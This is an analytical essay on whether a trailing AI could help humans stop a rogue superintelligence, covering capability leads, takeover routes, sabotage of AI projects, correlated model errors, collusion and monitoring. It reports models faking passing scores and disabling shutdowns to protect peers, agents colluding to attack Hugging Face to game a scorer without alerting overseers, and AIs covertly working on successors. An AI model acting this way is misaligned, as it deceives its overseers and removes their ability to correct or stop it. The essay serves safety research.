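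In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes milder measures, including outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. If a company's AIs could otherwise produce a much stronger successor every 30 days, a three-month lead would amount to three generations. Adding a 60-day wait to each cycle would reduce that lead to one generation.

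That holds only if everyone waits. A rival in a country without the law would gain 60 days on the leader with every generation and overtake it after two. Holding back only the leader would narrow the gap, but Cotra points out that a company with rivals close behind has less time to make its AI safe.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on ability instead of a waiting period. AI companies would agree on how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only for those that can show adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Such a limit would be an artificial plateau. A rival three months behind would catch up in three months if the leader stopped there, but the gap would hardly change if the leader showed adequate safeguards within two weeks and moved on.

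Companies would also need to agree on how to measure ability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which he gives the company's own figures and offers to collaborate. But he thinks perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

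He also warns that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. A company at the limit could keep improving its model this way without making it better at predicting text. Two companies could then have the same perplexity score but very different AIs, which would make the gap that the limit was supposed to close harder to see.

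A rogue AI would have no reason to follow these rules, but it would still need chips. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could require companies to declare. He thinks a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. An AI that its developer still trusts would be harder to deal with, because it could use a declared data centre to work on its own successor while appearing to do the research it was given.

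## How large a lead would be enough for a takeover?

An AI that suddenly became the world's best scientist, programmer and negotiator would still own no factories and command no soldiers at first. It would need time to turn its lead in intelligence into a lead in power. Meanwhile, the second-best AI would keep improving and people could prepare. A six-month lead might therefore be more than enough for a takeover if gaining that power takes weeks, but of little use if it takes years.

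### How intelligence becomes power

One route is to build things such as robots and weapons, along with the mines and power stations needed to supply them. This is slower than writing software, and hard to hide. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists several "superweapons" that advanced AI might make possible, some of which would need far more building than others. A missile shield that could stop a nuclear counterattack would take huge numbers of interceptors. A cyberweapon that suddenly disables a country's infrastructure is only software. A way of finding nuclear submarines might need new sensors, or just better analysis of data that navies already collect.

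A cyberweapon would be the quickest weapon to make, but it would leave the victim's nuclear missiles intact. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore count it as a lesser advantage than a "strategic monopoly", which would leave every rival at one state's mercy. An AI that attacked with software alone might still risk nuclear strikes on its data centres.

The other route is to take control of things that already exist. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company's AIs taking over the company, which then takes over the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps dirty tricks. An AI taking this route needs hardly any factories of its own, and its power can grow as fast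 as people are willing to trust it.

### Would six months be enough?

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how large a lead would be enough in July 2025, while discussing Vitalik's essay. Kokotajlo accepted that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular attack in time, but he feared that defenders six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI might think of an attack they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even during the intelligence explosion.

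Davidson replied that rolling out large-scale physical infrastructure takes years, and that a takeover would face similar delays. He thought that, compared with that, "a 6 month delay seems fine".

A simple model shows how much building times matter. Suppose an attack and the defences against it require the same amount of construction. The rogue AI starts building as soon as it can, and the defenders start when their own AI reaches the same level, *L* months later. If construction takes *B* months at a steady pace, the defenders have finished (*B* − *L*)/*B* of their work when the attack is ready.

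| Construction time | Defences finished, 3 months behind | Defences finished, 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 92% | 83% |
| 1 year | 75% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | None |
| 3 months | None | None |

If construction takes three years, Davidson is right that a six-month lag makes little difference, because the defender would have built 83% of its defences by the time the attacker finishes. If construction takes six months, a defender three months behind would have built half its defences and one six months behind would have built none, which fits Kokotajlo's view. Defenders do better if their measures are quicker to build than the attack, or if they start earlier with a weaker AI. It also matters what is left unfinished. Air filters in 83% of buildings would still slow an epidemic considerably, but a missile shield that covers 83% of a country may be of little use to the rest.

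Nobody knows how short construction times could become. JS Denain and Anson Ho could think of only one public analysis that works this out for a specific technology with explicit assumptions about AI (*The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI, 2026). In that analysis, Damon Binder designs a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour, and finds that the system could double in size in a matter of weeks.

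Growth that fast would make a head start matter more. If a robot industry doubles once a year, one that starts six months before an otherwise identical rival stays 1.4 times as large. If it doubles every month, it stays 64 times as large. Suppose a rogue AI starts with 1% of the world's industry and the other 99% doesn't grow at all. After six months of monthly doublings, the AI would still have less industry than everyone else. If its industry doubled every three weeks, it would have about four times as much as everyone else. But solar panels are only one part of an industry, and if chip factories or mines grew more slowly, they would hold back the rest.

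*AI 2027* offers some support for Davidson, because more than two years pass between Agent-4's arrival and the final attack. An aligned AI six months behind would have most of that time to prepare. Kokotajlo answers that the misaligned AIs would have gathered too much power by then, so the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a takeover, comes well before the attack. Davidson's years of construction help only if an independent defender is still allowed to build during them.

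Kokotajlo also expects the aligned AI to be further behind than the gap between companies would suggest. Making an AI trustworthy takes time, and he guesses that this "alignment tax" would set a careful company back by more than three months. If two companies are two months apart and the one behind takes four extra months for alignment, its AI is six months behind. The leading American companies now meet his three-month condition, at least by their public models' scores, but he wants it to hold during an intelligence explosion, when three months could bring as much progress as years normally would.

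### Attacks nobody thought to guard against

Kokotajlo's worry about an attack the defenders had missed would remain even if construction were slow. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people can expect a superintelligence to reach its goal even if they cannot predict how. Their example is Stockfish, a leading chess program. They cannot predict its moves, because that would require playing as well as it does, but they can easily predict that it would beat them.

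The AI researcher Abram Demski used this argument against Vitalik, who had gone through the weapons in *AI 2027* one at a time. Demski thought a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any specific plan people could come up with, so showing that each known plan might fail is only mildly reassuring. Another commenter suggested that an attacker might get around clean-air defenses by designing an unusual virus first, then selling the world filters that stop every virus except that one.

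This is a good argument against a defence that consists of a list of countermeasures. It is weaker as a prediction of who would win, because the chess example compares a program with people. Between two programs, the result depends on the difference in their strength. Under the Elo system, which rates players by their results, a player rated 100 points above the opponent can expect to score 64%, and one rated 400 points above can expect 91%, so the winner is predictable only when the gap is large. An AI slightly weaker than the rogue might not find the same attack, but it could search for attacks too, and would find many that no human would.

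Resources matter as well as skill. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and reached an estimated rating of about 3,500. The essay estimates that starting without a queen would lower that to roughly 1,500, so a grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it nearly every time. The essay also notes that AlphaZero taught human players no unstoppable attack, and its main lesson may have been to advance the pawn at the edge of the board slightly more often.

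The queen estimate is rough, since it adds up the values of single pawns, and a program trained to play without a queen would probably do better. More importantly, chess players can see the whole board and know all the rules, while people do not know all the rules of biology or of their own psychology, which leaves more room for surprises. A chess program also cannot persuade its opponent to resign. AlphaZero therefore shows that great skill does not always overcome a large material disadvantage, but we can't use it to estimate how many undiscovered attacks exist in the real world.

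Games also give some support to the other side. *The Problem* points out that in Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. A rival program six months behind on the same path could have been hopelessly outclassed for part of that year. But getting better at Go doesn't require building anything physical, so this is evidence of how fast a lead in intelligence can grow, and it is little evidence of how fast a lead in power can.

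Denain and Ho find it plausible that AIs would quickly become much better than human experts once they automated AI research, but they object to the assumption that enough brilliant AIs could then build almost anything in a year or two. They propose discussing specific technologies rather than unknown ones in general. For each, people would state how many AIs there are and what those AIs can do, then estimate how long the technology would take to build. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used this sort of reasoning to show that liquid fuel could take one there.

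Denain and Ho answer the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by starting with a billion AIs that are each only as good as the best human experts. If those AIs could build molecular machines within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, the people who expect such machines can say which extra ability would make the difference. This method can show that a dangerous technology is feasible, but it can't rule out a shortcut. Denain and Ho admit that they chose successful examples of this kind of forecasting, and that the failures might make it look worse.

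Defenders therefore have reason to favour measures that don't depend on knowing the attack in advance. Food stocks, sealed shelters and machines with no network connection would help against many plans, but they would do little against an AI that has persuaded people to put it in charge of the shelters.

### What history suggests

Kokotajlo argued that a short lead could be enough by starting from the Industrial Revolution. He thought a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world at that time could have conquered it, as if the Germany of 1939 had fought the whole world of 1910. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, he reasoned, the lead needed for world domination should shrink in proportion, to between about 4 months and 3 years. He still stood by this step after finding a mistake in another part of his argument.

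Six months falls near the bottom of that range. But no country ever had a 30-year lead over the whole world, so the starting figure is a guess. Germany's tanks and aircraft would also have needed fuel and spare parts that the industries of 1910 could not supply in quantity. And dividing 30 years by the speed of research assumes that factories speed up as much as research does, which Davidson disputes.

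In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo also looked for conquests that needed only a modest advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, to attack an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at their first meeting. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons, but by 1513 he had seized important ports around the Indian Ocean.

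All three had better weapons, but nothing close to godlike technology. Kokotajlo thinks they were also better at strategy and diplomacy because of experience from earlier conquests. He concludes that an AI only somewhat better than its rivals might take over too. Matthew Barnett objected in the comments that disease mattered far more. Smallpox killed between 60% and 90% of the Inca population within a few years, and Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people were immune to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. His best counterexample to Barnett's objection is Albuquerque, because plague played no part in that campaign. But Albuquerque wanted ports, which are much easier to take and hold than an empire.

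Cortés needed native allies to conquer the Aztecs. For the final assault on their capital, Tenochtitlán, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Many of these allies resented Aztec rule, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with them. A rogue AI could likewise help one side in a human conflict and then rule both. This would be harder if its potential allies had their own AI to warn them.

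Cortés did face one rival with the same technology, a force twice the size of his that the Spanish governor sent to arrest him. He defeated it in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his own army.

The American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from July 1945 to August 1949, is the best-known case of a large lead that did not produce domination. In *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, the political scientist Paul Avey describes how limited the American nuclear force was at first. The United States had 2 atomic bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946 and 13 in 1947. Until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 of its bombers could carry them, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In a practice attack ordered later that year, no crew hit its target.

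The Soviet Union had no bomb, but it had about 175 army divisions. American planners thought these could overrun continental Europe within six months, and some thought it would take only two months. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), the planners estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take 400 atomic bombs. The United States had about 170 when the first Soviet test ended its monopoly. At that year's rate of production, it would have needed roughly two more years to reach 400.

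A four-year lead in the most powerful weapon yet made was therefore too short to give the United States a comparable lead in overall power, mainly because it produced bombs slowly. This history strongly supports Davidson's argument. But the United States also held back. President Truman hoped for international control of the bomb, kept the weapons out of military hands in peacetime, and said he prayed he would never have to use them again, although he was prepared to. A rogue AI might not have held back, but it would have faced the same production limit, with only nine bombs in 1946.

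The atomic monopoly did give the United States some influence. Soviet leaders privately feared an atomic attack, and Avey thinks this is partly why they avoided direct confrontation before 1948 and accepted defeat in the Berlin blockade rather than escalate. He admits there is little direct evidence of their reasoning during that crisis. A rogue AI with a similar lead might make people cautious long before it was powerful enough to force them to obey.

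American leaders also did not know how long the monopoly would last, and Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes forecasts of other countries' progress as a crucial influence on their policy. A rogue AI would have the same problem. If it expected a rival to catch up within months, it might have to either attack before it was ready or lose its lead.

### Stopping the leader before it is ready

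Weaker countries could also act before a lead turns into power. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage any project that might give one state control over the rest or escape its owner's control. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state would try for a monopoly if it expected its rivals to wreck the project first.

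The rivals could begin with espionage, then bribe or blackmail insiders or hack the project to covertly disrupt training. If that failed, they could openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power stations, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. This plan is attractive because sabotage takes much less ability than building an equally good AI, and a country whose AI is a year behind can still have missiles.

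Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leader could not protect itself in time. Building a huge data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, adding several years, and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. A project with a six-month lead would remain exposed for all six months unless it had started digging years earlier or its AI had made construction much faster.

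The espionage looks feasible. Kokotajlo said in an interview with Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies have told him China has probably penetrated their companies already and could take what it wanted. But spies would also have to recognise when a project became dangerous. A better training method might produce a sudden jump in ability without any new construction that satellites could photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it, yet a threat of sabotage also depends on knowing what a rival is doing.

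States might also hesitate to take preventive action. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks it is reasonable to expect countries to consider such action, including war, because waiting could leave them helpless. People considered preventive action against nuclear rivals too. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but both rivals still got the bomb.

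If a state did act, it might start a wider war. To reduce that danger, Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, keep data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside. They also want countries to promise not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Kokotajlo's Plan A relies on a similar vulnerability.

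All of this works better against an ambitious government than against a rogue AI. A missile can destroy a data centre, but not copies of the AI that have already spread to thousands of other computers. Covert sabotage could create the problem it was meant to prevent, if corrupted training data made an AI less predictable without making it less capable. The method is most useful early, while the dangerous AI still depends on one large, known site, but that is also when its owners are most likely to insist it is safe.

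### Absorbing the competition

The leader can also act early. When asked how everyone else falls so far behind in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo said he imagines the leading AIs and their companies spending 2028 trying to "gobble up, partner with, or squash their competitors". The scenario shows only part of this, with the American projects merging in the slowdown ending, but he assumes a merger in the race ending too. Nobody would then be left to develop the defending AI.

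A leader can extend its advantage without weapons. A company with a much better product can take its rivals' customers, and with them the money for the next generation of chips. In his review, Kokotajlo lists other ways a leader's advantage can grow: investors and talented researchers prefer the front-runner, more users provide more data, and large companies often lobby for rules that keep newcomers out. An AI that was superhuman at business and politics could do all of this while appearing to work hard for its owners.

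Governments might even welcome a merger, as in the slowdown ending, because it would pool scarce computing power against a foreign rival and leave more time for safety work. Davidson sees Vitalik's argument as a reason not to merge. If defenders can hold out from somewhat behind, that makes a world in which only one of several companies solves alignment much safer, and merging them all into one project would remove that protection. Merging makes sense only if one is confident that the merged project's AI will be aligned.

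It would also take time, which is the kind of obstacle Davidson has in mind. Competition authorities can spend many months examining a large merger, though a government in a hurry could approve it quickly. An American company could not easily buy its leading Chinese rivals, so in Kokotajlo's version two centres of power remain and their AIs make a deal.

Open-weight models are the hardest to absorb, because a company that buys the developer still cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Defenders would keep those copies, but these would soon be out of date without new training.

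## Would the second-best AI be on the side of humans?

An AI just behind the leader makes people less safe if it takes the leader's side. It might help people because it is aligned. A misaligned AI might also help if it expected to gain more that way than by joining a takeover.

### If one AI is misaligned, are the others?

Suppose three companies each build a superintelligence, and each AI has a 30% chance of being misaligned. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three are misaligned is 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the risks are perfectly correlated, the AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned, and the chance that all three are misaligned is 30%.

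The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a method all three companies use produces misaligned AIs, and that otherwise each AI independently has a 12.5% chance of being misaligned. Each AI's total risk is still 30%, but the chance that all three are misaligned is now about 20%. Adding more companies that use the same method hardly helps, because if the method fails, their AIs will be misaligned too.

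When people need the second-best AI, they already know that the best one has gone rogue. Unless the risks are independent, this makes the other AIs less likely to be aligned. The second-best AI's chance of being aligned is still 70% with independent risks, but only 29% in the mixed example.

Such failures could arise because companies train on much the same text, read each other's research and sometimes train on each other's models. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's reply to Vitalik, Abram Demski argued that even hundreds of leading companies would use similar methods and data. Text written by one AI can also enter another's training data and make it behave like the first. Competition is another shared cause. Kokotajlo expects DeepCent's AI to be misaligned because DeepCent has been racing as hard as OpenBrain.

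### Shared mistakes

Researchers have measured how often current models make the same mistakes, though nobody can yet measure whether two superintelligences would go wrong together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one dataset, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. On another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

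Using models from different companies made little difference. On the first dataset, two models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, and the most accurate models were the most likely to make the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. The measure therefore compares the agreement the researchers observed with the agreement they would expect by chance:

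similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy.

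The researchers also had nine models grade other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test. An AI that checks a similar AI's work may therefore miss the errors that people most need it to catch.

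Some of this agreement may have more mundane causes. A wrong option can be tempting to anyone, and where the official answer is itself wrong, the best models will be marked wrong together for answering correctly. Both studies also used models that are now old, and multiple-choice questions are very different from the decisions a defending AI would face. More worryingly, in a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend among models with extra training to follow instructions, and developers try to shape a model's behaviour at that same stage.

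Two AIs could make the same mistakes, such as getting the same chemistry question wrong, and still have completely different goals. Even with different goals, they could be dangerous together, since an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants staples could both gain from removing human control. Two AIs with identical training might also each want power for itself, which would make them rivals. Correlated training makes it more likely that both AIs are misaligned, but it doesn't determine whether they would cooperate.

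### Do AIs protect one another?

Potter and colleagues tested this more directly in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). They put eight models from American and Chinese developers in charge of assessing another AI or managing the server that held its parameters. Doing the job honestly would get the other AI shut down or deleted. Nobody told the models to prevent this, but all eight sometimes did, for example by giving a failing AI a passing score or disabling the shutdown.

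Models protected other AIs from shutdown at widely varying rates. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an AI it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when another AI was present and in 1% when it was alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually acted openly, refusing the task and arguing that the other AI deserved an appeal. The models also protected uncooperative AIs, but less often.

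A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, suggests that this behaviour is not specifically loyalty among AIs. It confirmed the direction of the effect in five of the models, although some of the rates were very different. It then gave four models the same history of working together but replaced the other AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The models protected the human about as often as they had protected the AI. The behaviour was also generally less common in the larger models of one family, so it does not simply increase with ability.

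Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team does not know why the models do this. The models may be overapplying a lesson about avoiding harm, or playing a role. The test scenarios were set at a company called OpenBrain, like the one in *AI 2027*, so a model that knew the story may have been acting it out. A tendency to protect colleagues of any kind, though not a conspiracy against humans, would still be a problem if people asked the second-best AI to help shut down a rogue AI it had worked with.

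The clearest case of AIs cooperating against their developer's wishes happened by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a very difficult hacking test, each supposedly working alone. In *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, Basu (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised themselves into a hierarchy. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company, and many of these recognised that the attack had nothing to do with their assignment. Investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that actually alerted it.

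Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents often helped the group even when this did nothing for their own task, and some gave up their own chance of success. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer. The incident felt to her more than halfway to a full takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier.

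All of these agents came from one developer and had the same kind of task, and nobody had offered them anything for reporting the others. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether a Google model would join an OpenAI model against Google. It is stronger evidence against a plan that relies on an older model from the company that built the rogue AI, as in *AI 2027*, where Agent-3 raises the alarm about Agent-4. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that if the older models had colluded, OpenBrain might never have caught Agent-4.

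If models from several companies each broke into outside systems during tests, that alone would not show collusion, because the models might share a weakness or their testers might have made the same mistake. Contact between the models, or signs that they were working towards a common goal, would be better evidence of collusion.

### Would a misaligned AI bargain with humans?

Lukas Finnveden expects that if there are several superintelligences and all are misaligned, they will overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Tom Davidson asked why they would make a deal with one another when they could make one with people. Just one of them could inform on all the others, and people can openly offer a reward for doing so.

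The reward would have to be worth more to an AI than it expects to gain from a takeover. Suppose three AIs think a joint takeover has a 50% chance of success. They would share the world equally if it worked and get nothing if it failed, so each expects a sixth of the world's future resources on average. An AI that values every extra planet as much as the last would inform on the others only if people offered it more than a sixth. If it thought there was a 50% chance that people would break their promise, it would want more than a third.

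An AI that wanted fewer resources would accept a much smaller offer. If 0.1% of future resources satisfied it almost as well as a third, it would prefer a guaranteed 0.1% to an even chance of a third. Davidson therefore thinks people may not need to offer very much. Finnveden agrees about such AIs but worries about those that want far more. He doubts that people would credibly offer them a large part of the future, and says that if our hopes depend on such an offer, we should count what we would give away as a serious loss.

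Davidson thinks people can make more credible promises than a misaligned AI can. People can use courts and contracts that they are committed to upholding, whereas an AI plotting a takeover is planning to lie and break the law, which gives its partners reason to doubt it. He compares this with revolutions, whose leaders often turn on each other once they have destroyed the rule of law. The second-best AI would have particular reason to worry, because a stronger partner could cheat it after the takeover. A wide capability gap therefore makes the weaker AI a less useful ally for humans, but it should also make that AI more reluctant to join a takeover.

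Finnveden replies that the AIs needn't trust each other's promises if each can keep some bargaining power after the takeover. The jointly designed successor in *AI 2027* is an attempt at this. Davidson answers that people could make such arrangements too, and could also use the law. But Finnveden points out that a few individuals cannot give an AI weapons, or legal rights that nobody will reverse, without a government's help. He says a large Bitcoin wallet might be enough for an AI with modest wants.

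Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thinks the idea is hopeless because humans could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence. In this view, the superintelligence would betray humans once they were no longer useful, and any tool it gave them for checking its honesty would have a hidden flaw. This objection is strong if the informer is the strongest AI, but weaker if other AIs can check the tool, or if the informer only has to hand over evidence and then receive what it was promised.

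People would also have to decide whether the informer was telling the truth. Davidson imagines evidence that anyone could understand, such as records showing that an AI had tried to copy itself out of its developer's computers. Finnveden thinks that once AIs pass some level of ability, people probably could not tell which ones were misaligned, or which technical proposals would leave humans in control. An accusation might depend on facts they could not check, or on an argument too long and complicated for them to find the mistake. A rogue AI could also accuse the aligned one first.

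Davidson grants that careful plotters might choose only plans that other AIs would struggle to explain to humans. But that would rule out many simpler plans, which would make a takeover harder.

Finally, Finnveden doubts human competence: even if a generous offer would prevent a takeover, he thinks it is less than 50% likely that people would make it. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals and that humans might not, though he noted that a few people with something to offer could be enough. Davidson's case is most persuasive for AIs not far above human level, while courts still work and people can follow the evidence, and Finnveden's for AIs so far ahead of us that we would be guessing whom to believe. Both favour trying to offer deals.

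### Can people make collusion difficult?

Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can readily prevent collusion, even among superintelligent systems that answer questions. Collusion gets harder as the AIs' knowledge, abilities and situations become more varied, and harder still if their roles set them against each other. For example, an AI auditor could be rewarded for finding faults in another AI's work, while a third AI attacked the plans of both. Developers have practical reasons to build such varied systems anyway, so Drexler considers it a mistake to assume that advanced AIs will inevitably collude.

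Drexler also thinks having more AIs helps, because each extra member of a conspiracy could expose it. If each AI had an independent 5% chance of informing, the chance that at least one would inform is 40% with 10 AIs and 92% with 50. But copies of one model are not independent. If each of the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident had had a 1% chance of alerting OpenAI, about 12 would have done so. Drexler's argument depends on the AIs having different goals as well as different assigned jobs.

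It also becomes less reassuring as AIs become more capable. Finnveden supports efforts to make collusion harder, but thinks that removing every opportunity for it starts to seem extremely hard as AIs become increasingly superhuman. More capable AIs would be better at working out what the others want and predicting which of them would join in. In the studies of shared errors, more accurate models were also more alike, so the variety that Drexler counts on may shrink when people need it most.

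Nobody has proved that superintelligences would or wouldn't collude. Drexler's argument that they wouldn't is strongest for a large, varied group of AIs that only answer questions, since they have little to offer each other. It is weaker for two AIs that each run an army, which is closer to the situation in *AI 2027*.

### The careful company may fall behind

Even if one company builds an aligned AI, it may not be the second-best. Kokotajlo guesses that alignment work would delay a careful company by more than three months, which implies that the leading companies will tend to be those that skipped it.

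Suppose three companies are equally far along in developing AI. Two skimp on safety, and each ends up with a 50% chance of a misaligned AI. The third spends four extra months reducing its risk to 10%. The two careless companies then have the best and second-best AIs, and the AI people would most like to rely on is in third place. During an intelligence explosion, a four-month delay would put it even further behind.

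After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI slowed its development of new models to strengthen its safeguards, according to Basu. A competitor that did not slow down would have gained on it. A rule that made every company spend the same time on safety would remove that disadvantage. Customers may also pay more for an AI they can trust, which would help the careful company recover some of the money it lost, but not the time.

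Companies could reduce the cost by sharing their safety methods, but this would make their AIs more alike. In the earlier example of three AIs with independent risks of 30%, suppose a shared method halves each risk but makes all three succeed or fail together. The chance that at least one is misaligned falls from 66% to 15%, but the chance that all three are misaligned rises from 2.7% to 15%. Sharing is clearly a good idea if a single misaligned AI could destroy everything, but less clearly so if one aligned AI could protect everyone.

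### One project or several?

The same trade-off applies to merging AI companies into one project. The table uses the earlier made-up figures, with a 30% risk for each AI. In the "partly shared" row, 20 of the 30 percentage points come from a method that all the companies use.

| Arrangement | At least one AI misaligned | No aligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| One project | 30% | 30% |
| Three projects, independent risks | 66% | 2.7% |
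| Three projects, partly shared risks | 46% | 20% |
| Three projects, perfectly correlated risks | 30% | 30% |

Three projects with independent risks are safer than one if aligned AIs would hold off a misaligned AI more than 57% of the time. If the risks are partly shared, the aligned AIs would have to win about 63% of the time. One project would be at least as safe as three if aligned AIs could never win, because only the middle column would then matter. If they always won, only the last column would matter, and three projects would be at least as safe as one.

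A merged project might also be safer than any of the three alone. It could take the extra months because it would have no domestic competitor to beat, and it could put all the best safety researchers on one AI. If that halved its risk to 15%, three projects with independent risks would be safer only if their aligned AIs won more than about 80% of the time. If the risks were partly shared, there would be a 20% chance that none of the three had an aligned AI, so the single project would be safer even if the defence always worked.

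Having several projects keeps the extra chances at alignment that Davidson wants, and it also lets people compare AIs. An independent AI can test the leader's work and report a misaligned AI. Other companies can also learn from a failure at one company before their own AIs become as powerful. If a merged project had a misaligned AI, people might see no sign of a problem, because the only AIs available to inspect it would be the project's own. Whoever ran the project would also have enormous power, even if its AI were aligned.

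Kokotajlo agrees that a single dominant AI would be dangerous, but he doesn't expect competition to solve the problem. At least one of the competing AIs would have to be aligned, which he thinks is unlikely in a race. He would rather countries regulate the development of advanced AI together, which he believes could work even if attack is generally easier than defence. He says this would be "one hegemon" only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. Another commenter, Noah Weinberger, objects that the United States and China are permanent members of the Council, so either can veto a binding agreement. He thinks smaller agreements are more realistic, such as one between Canada and the European Union, but the leading AI companies are in the United States and China.

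## Can people use a weaker AI's advice against a stronger AI?

Even if the second-best AI is loyal, it can do little unless people act on its advice. It has to notice the threat, explain it in terms people can follow, and convince them even if the rogue AI is more persuasive. People then have to act in time. If each of these four steps had an independent 80% chance of success, the advice would save people only 41% of the time. At 95% per step, it would save them 81% of the time.

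### Noticing and explaining

A weaker AI may be good at noticing trouble, as the small model alias2-mini was in the network experiments. False alarms may be the harder problem. For example, an AI might monitor 10,000 other AIs, one of which is rogue. If it has a 90% chance of catching the rogue and wrongly accuses 1% of the rest, people will receive about 100 false alarms and at most one real one. They may stop looking after investigating a few dozen alarms and finding nothing.

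Hospitals had this problem with a tool for predicting sepsis from the medical software company Epic. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the two sceptics behind the joint article in Asterisk, describe the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones that someone had already spotted. A detector for rogue AIs could fail in the same way if its developers trained it only on AIs that people had already caught.

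An adviser may also see that a plan is dangerous without being able to show why. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. If judging a rogue AI's plans were like chess, people would have to trust their adviser's judgment without being able to check it, while the rogue AI asked them to trust its judgment too.

### Is there a ceiling near human level?

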